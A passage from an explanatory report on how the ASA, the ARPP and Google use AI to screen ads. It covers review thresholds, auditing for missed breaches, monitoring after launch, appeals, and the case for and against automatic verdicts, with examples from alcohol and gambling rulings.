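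These limits depend on how much harm a missed breach would do. If a review costs £60 and a missed breach in a gambling ad that attracts children costs £3,000, staff should review any such ad with more than a 2% chance of being a breach. Nobody can measure the cost of a missed breach precisely, but every threshold implies a figure for it. A regulator that spends £60 on each review and only reviews ads with more than a 10% chance of being a breach is treating a missed breach as a £600 loss.

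An advertiser using the same checker would probably choose a different threshold. It bears the burden of every false alarm, but much of the harm from a missed violation falls on the public, so it has a reason to ignore all but the most confident warnings.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. Verdicts with 90% confidence may be right much less often, so the tester should group audited ads by score and count the breaches in each group. The share of breaches among ads that only just reached the threshold determines whether to raise it and flag fewer ads. Overall precision doesn't measure that share, which may be 10% or 1% even if 40% of all flagged ads are breaches.

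In its project on people who look under 25, the ASA set a wide threshold so that the model flagged anyone who might be under 30. Experts rated 1.7% of the ads with faces "red", for clear breaches, and 7.8% "amber", for possible ones. The red ads came from eight advertisers. The ASA referred one for formal investigation, which ended in an upheld ruling, and obtained assurances from the others.

### What regulators and platforms automate

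The ASA's monitoring system processed 28 million ads in 2024 and nearly 60 million in 2025. That growth is part of a broader move away from waiting for complaints. Proactive work took up 5% of the ASA's regulatory resources in 2012 and 45% by the end of 2025, according to its annual report. AI tools now also help speed up formal investigations, though the ASA doesn't think they can replace many of its teams' "subtle and subjective judgements".

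The ASA's newest published system checks more than 10,000 paid gambling ads a month against all the gambling rules. *All eyes on the World Cup* (ASA, 2026) describes an "agentic" model, which can carry out several steps by itself. The model identifies possible problems, then searches past ASA decisions to assess the ad against the rules. Gambling experts receive the high-risk ads and "still always make the final decision" about action. By early July 2026, the ASA had acted on 17 gambling ads that its AI systems had identified that year.

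During the World Cup, the ASA reviewed nearly 10,000 pieces of gambling content in four weeks and had 36 ads removed, or about one in 280. Doubtful cases can outnumber clear breaches. In a separate sweep of almost 400 posts by gambling operators, about 5% were clearly problematic and 10% needed further investigation (ASA's *Keeping gambling advertising responsible and protecting young people*). Together with the red and amber ratings for under-25s, these figures suggest that much of the human work is deciding cases that even experts can't settle at first sight.

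France's advertising regulator, the ARPP, uses AI both before and after ads appear. Its *Rapport au Parlement* (2026) describes an assistant, built on Google's Gemini models and calibrated to the ARPP's rules, that helps analyse television and video ads. The ARPP gave 27,295 opinions on television and on-demand ads before broadcast in 2025, 85.8% of them favourable. It also used AI to analyse 400,000 influencer posts. A jury still rules on complaints and issued 60 opinions that year. No accuracy figures for the assistant seem to be public.

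There is less public information about automation in the Netherlands and India. The Dutch Media Authority, a public regulator, fined an influencer for the first time in 2024, over undisclosed ads on TikTok, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A fine does more direct harm than a mistaken flag, so it calls for stronger evidence. Mondal's *Influencer ad disclosures worsen in 2025* reports that India's self-regulator, ASCI, checked disclosure by 100 leading influencers, a group small enough to review by hand.

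Google has gone further and let software make some decisions alone. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three levels. Experts and a language model write descriptions of images that do and don't break a policy, and software compares each new image with them. If one kind of match outnumbers the other by a set margin, the software decides. Otherwise, a language model judges the image, and a person sees it if the model has low confidence.

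No newer accuracy figures for this system seem to be public, but Google's current penalties can be severe. Rijo (2026), in *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension*, reports that advertisers who use AI likenesses of public figures face suspension on detection, without warning.

### From a flag to a ruling

An automated flag can lead to a lot of work, as the ASA's 2025 case *Au Vodka Ltd* shows. The case came out of an AI sweep of alcohol ads and covers three ads for a peach-flavoured drink. One person complained that the first was aimed at under-18s. The ASA challenged the other two under rule 18.16, which bars people who are, or seem to be, under 25 from drinking or playing a significant role in alcohol ads.

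| Ad | Advertiser's reply | What decided the case |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok post by Lucinda Strafford, a reality television star | A screenshot showed that all her followers were adults | The screenshot had no data for ages 13 to 17, and TikTok had no tools for keeping the ad from under-18s |
| Facebook ad with the influencer Kai Cenat | He was 23, but the ad was for a US audience | Users with their location set to Great Britain could see it |
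| Facebook ad with an unnamed woman | She was 24, and using her was an oversight | Her age, which the advertiser confirmed |

The Council upheld both challenges. Grocery Gazette's *Advertising watchdog bans Au Vodka ads over under-18 breaches* (2025) reported the bans on 24 September, 14 to 21 weeks after the ads were seen.

A checker could have decided the third case from the video, because the woman looked under 25 and the rule covers anyone who does. For the second, it would also have needed to know where the ad appeared. In the first case, the video could not show how old its viewers were. The screenshot seemed to provide their ages, but someone had to notice that an age group was missing.

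Other flags lead to cases about evidence. Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights December 2025* describes three fashion brands' search ads, which the monitoring system flagged for claims such as "Sustainable Style". The ASA ruled against the ads because they didn't explain the basis of the claims and the brands didn't supply strong enough evidence.

### Counting the breaches a checker missed

Staff see every ad the checker flags, so they can measure its precision as they work. To measure its recall, they also need to find breaches among the ads that nobody has read.

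In the earlier illustration based on the alcohol trial, a checker catches 156 breaches and passes 5,610 ads. If staff read a random 200 of the passed ads and found three breaches, or 1.5%, those results would suggest about 84 missed breaches in total and a recall of 65%. But with so few breaches in the sample, the 95% interval around that 1.5% runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The checker could therefore have missed between 17 and 243 breaches, for a recall between 90% and 39%.

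A larger sample narrows the range. The table assumes that 1.5% of the passed ads in each sample turn out to be breaches.

| Passed ads read | Breaches found | Likely misses in all 5,610 | Likely recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 17–243 | 39–90% |
| 1,000 | 15 | 47–138 | 53–77% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 57–120 | 57–73% |

Reading 2,000 ads at three minutes each would take 100 hours. The regulator can use that time better if the checker's scores are informative. Suppose staff read all 600 ads that came closest to the threshold and find 72 breaches, then read a random 1,400 of the other 5,010 and find three. They have still read 2,000 ads, but recall is now likely between 60% and 68%. Staff should keep some of the sample for low-scoring ads, because a well-disguised breach may get a very low score.

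Mistakes by the auditors can distort these estimates. If an auditor wrongly finds a breach in 1% of compliant ads, a sample of 200 will contain about two false misses, nearly as many as the three real ones. A second auditor should check every apparent miss without knowing what the first decided.

Comparing two checkers can't replace an audit, because the comparison leaves out violations that both missed. Luo and colleagues report a "relative recall" of 63.4% for Google's method on tobacco images, against 48.2% for an older model. These are shares of the violations that at least one of the two found. The figures also imply that the new method found only about 24% of the violations that the older model found. If the two methods' successes were unrelated, 24% would be a better estimate of the new method's true recall. But the methods may have been good at different kinds of image, in which case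 its true recall would be higher than 24%.

### Checks after launch

A checker that passed its tests in January may be less reliable by June, because advertisers, models and rules all change. A monthly audit of a random sample of the ads it approved would detect a large decline. The regulator can pool several months of audits for a more precise estimate if nothing important changed during that period.

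Staff may also start dismissing flags too quickly after a long run of false alarms, such as 20 in a row. Two people should independently judge a sample of flagged and passed ads, mixed together and without the checker's reasons. This measures how far they agree with each other, and comparing their verdicts with ordinary reviews would show whether the flags influence staff decisions.

Before switching to a new model or prompt, the regulator should run the old and new versions on the same recent ads and have people judge the ones on which they differ. If the versions disagree on 120 of 5,000 ads, people need to judge only those 120 to tell which version is more accurate on the set, because both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The regulator should also test both versions on a fixed set of cases with known verdicts, to catch mistakes they share.

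A change in the Code requires new cases as well as new instructions. A checker that searches past decisions also needs an up-to-date collection. When the ASA reversed its ruling on the "Ladbucks" ads, for example, the old decision became a misleading precedent.

Appeals can reveal mistakes that audits miss. Suppose a checker issues 10,000 bans and one is wrong because of a label that only one small brewer uses. A random audit of 200 bans has a 2% chance of including it, but the brewer will notice immediately. The appeal should go to a person who can hear new evidence and decide the case afresh. The ASA's Independent Review would be too narrow for this, since its grounds are substantial flaws or new evidence that nobody could reasonably have supplied earlier.

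A low number of appeals would be weak evidence that the checker is accurate, as with the Independent Review. Advertisers have no reason to appeal when the checker wrongly passes their ad, so the public still needs a way to complain to a person about approved ads.

### Automatic verdicts on definite rules

Automatic verdicts are easiest to justify where a rule is definite and the ad contains all the relevant facts. Rule 18.19, on stating the strength of alcohol-free drinks, is a good candidate because ads in the ASA's trial often seemed to break it. A checker could apply one standard to every brand, including small ones that nobody complains about, and leave staff more time for difficult cases.

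Speed is a weaker argument than it appears. Taylor Wessing found that an average of 167 days passed between an ad and its ruling, but that includes time for the advertiser to respond and for staff and the Council to decide. An instant verdict would remove the advertiser's chance to respond, which Utility Warehouse used to show that its "unlimited" plan was unlimited. Advertisers can also act long before a ruling, as Au Vodka did when it took down the ad with the 24-year-old.

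One objection to automatic verdicts is that they weaken accountability. The Council's members can explain a decision, hear new arguments and change their minds. A model's explanation may not give the real reason for its verdict, so an advertiser could rebut every point in it without addressing that reason. The Council could approve a checker for one rule and take responsibility for its verdicts, but that responsibility would mean little unless members regularly saw the checker's mistakes and could switch it off.

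The other objection is that software repeats its errors. If the ASA issued automatic verdicts on 60 million ads a year and wrongly banned one in 1,000, that would be about 60,000 ads. By comparison, all its work in 2025 led advertisers to amend or remove 22,383 ads. Google's system also copies a violation label to images that look similar, which saves work but also spreads any wrong label.

When a model repeats an error, a single correction can fix every instance, whereas human errors are harder to find because they vary from case to case. This favours automation where the likely errors are common ones that an audit will catch. But a small brewer with an unusual label may still lose a campaign before anyone corrects the system.

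For rule 18.19, the ASA could automate its Advice Notices, which only explain a possible breach, before it considers automating bans. A checker could send a notice, with a link for reaching a person, when it finds no alcohol percentage in an ad. Staff could take over if the advertiser disagreed or did nothing. A mistaken notice would take up a few minutes of the advertiser's time.

The notices would also provide evidence on whether to automate bans. In the worked example, an automatic ban made sense only when the chance of a breach was above 98%. If assessors checked 150 randomly chosen notices and found no mistakes, the ASA could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of its notices were wrong.
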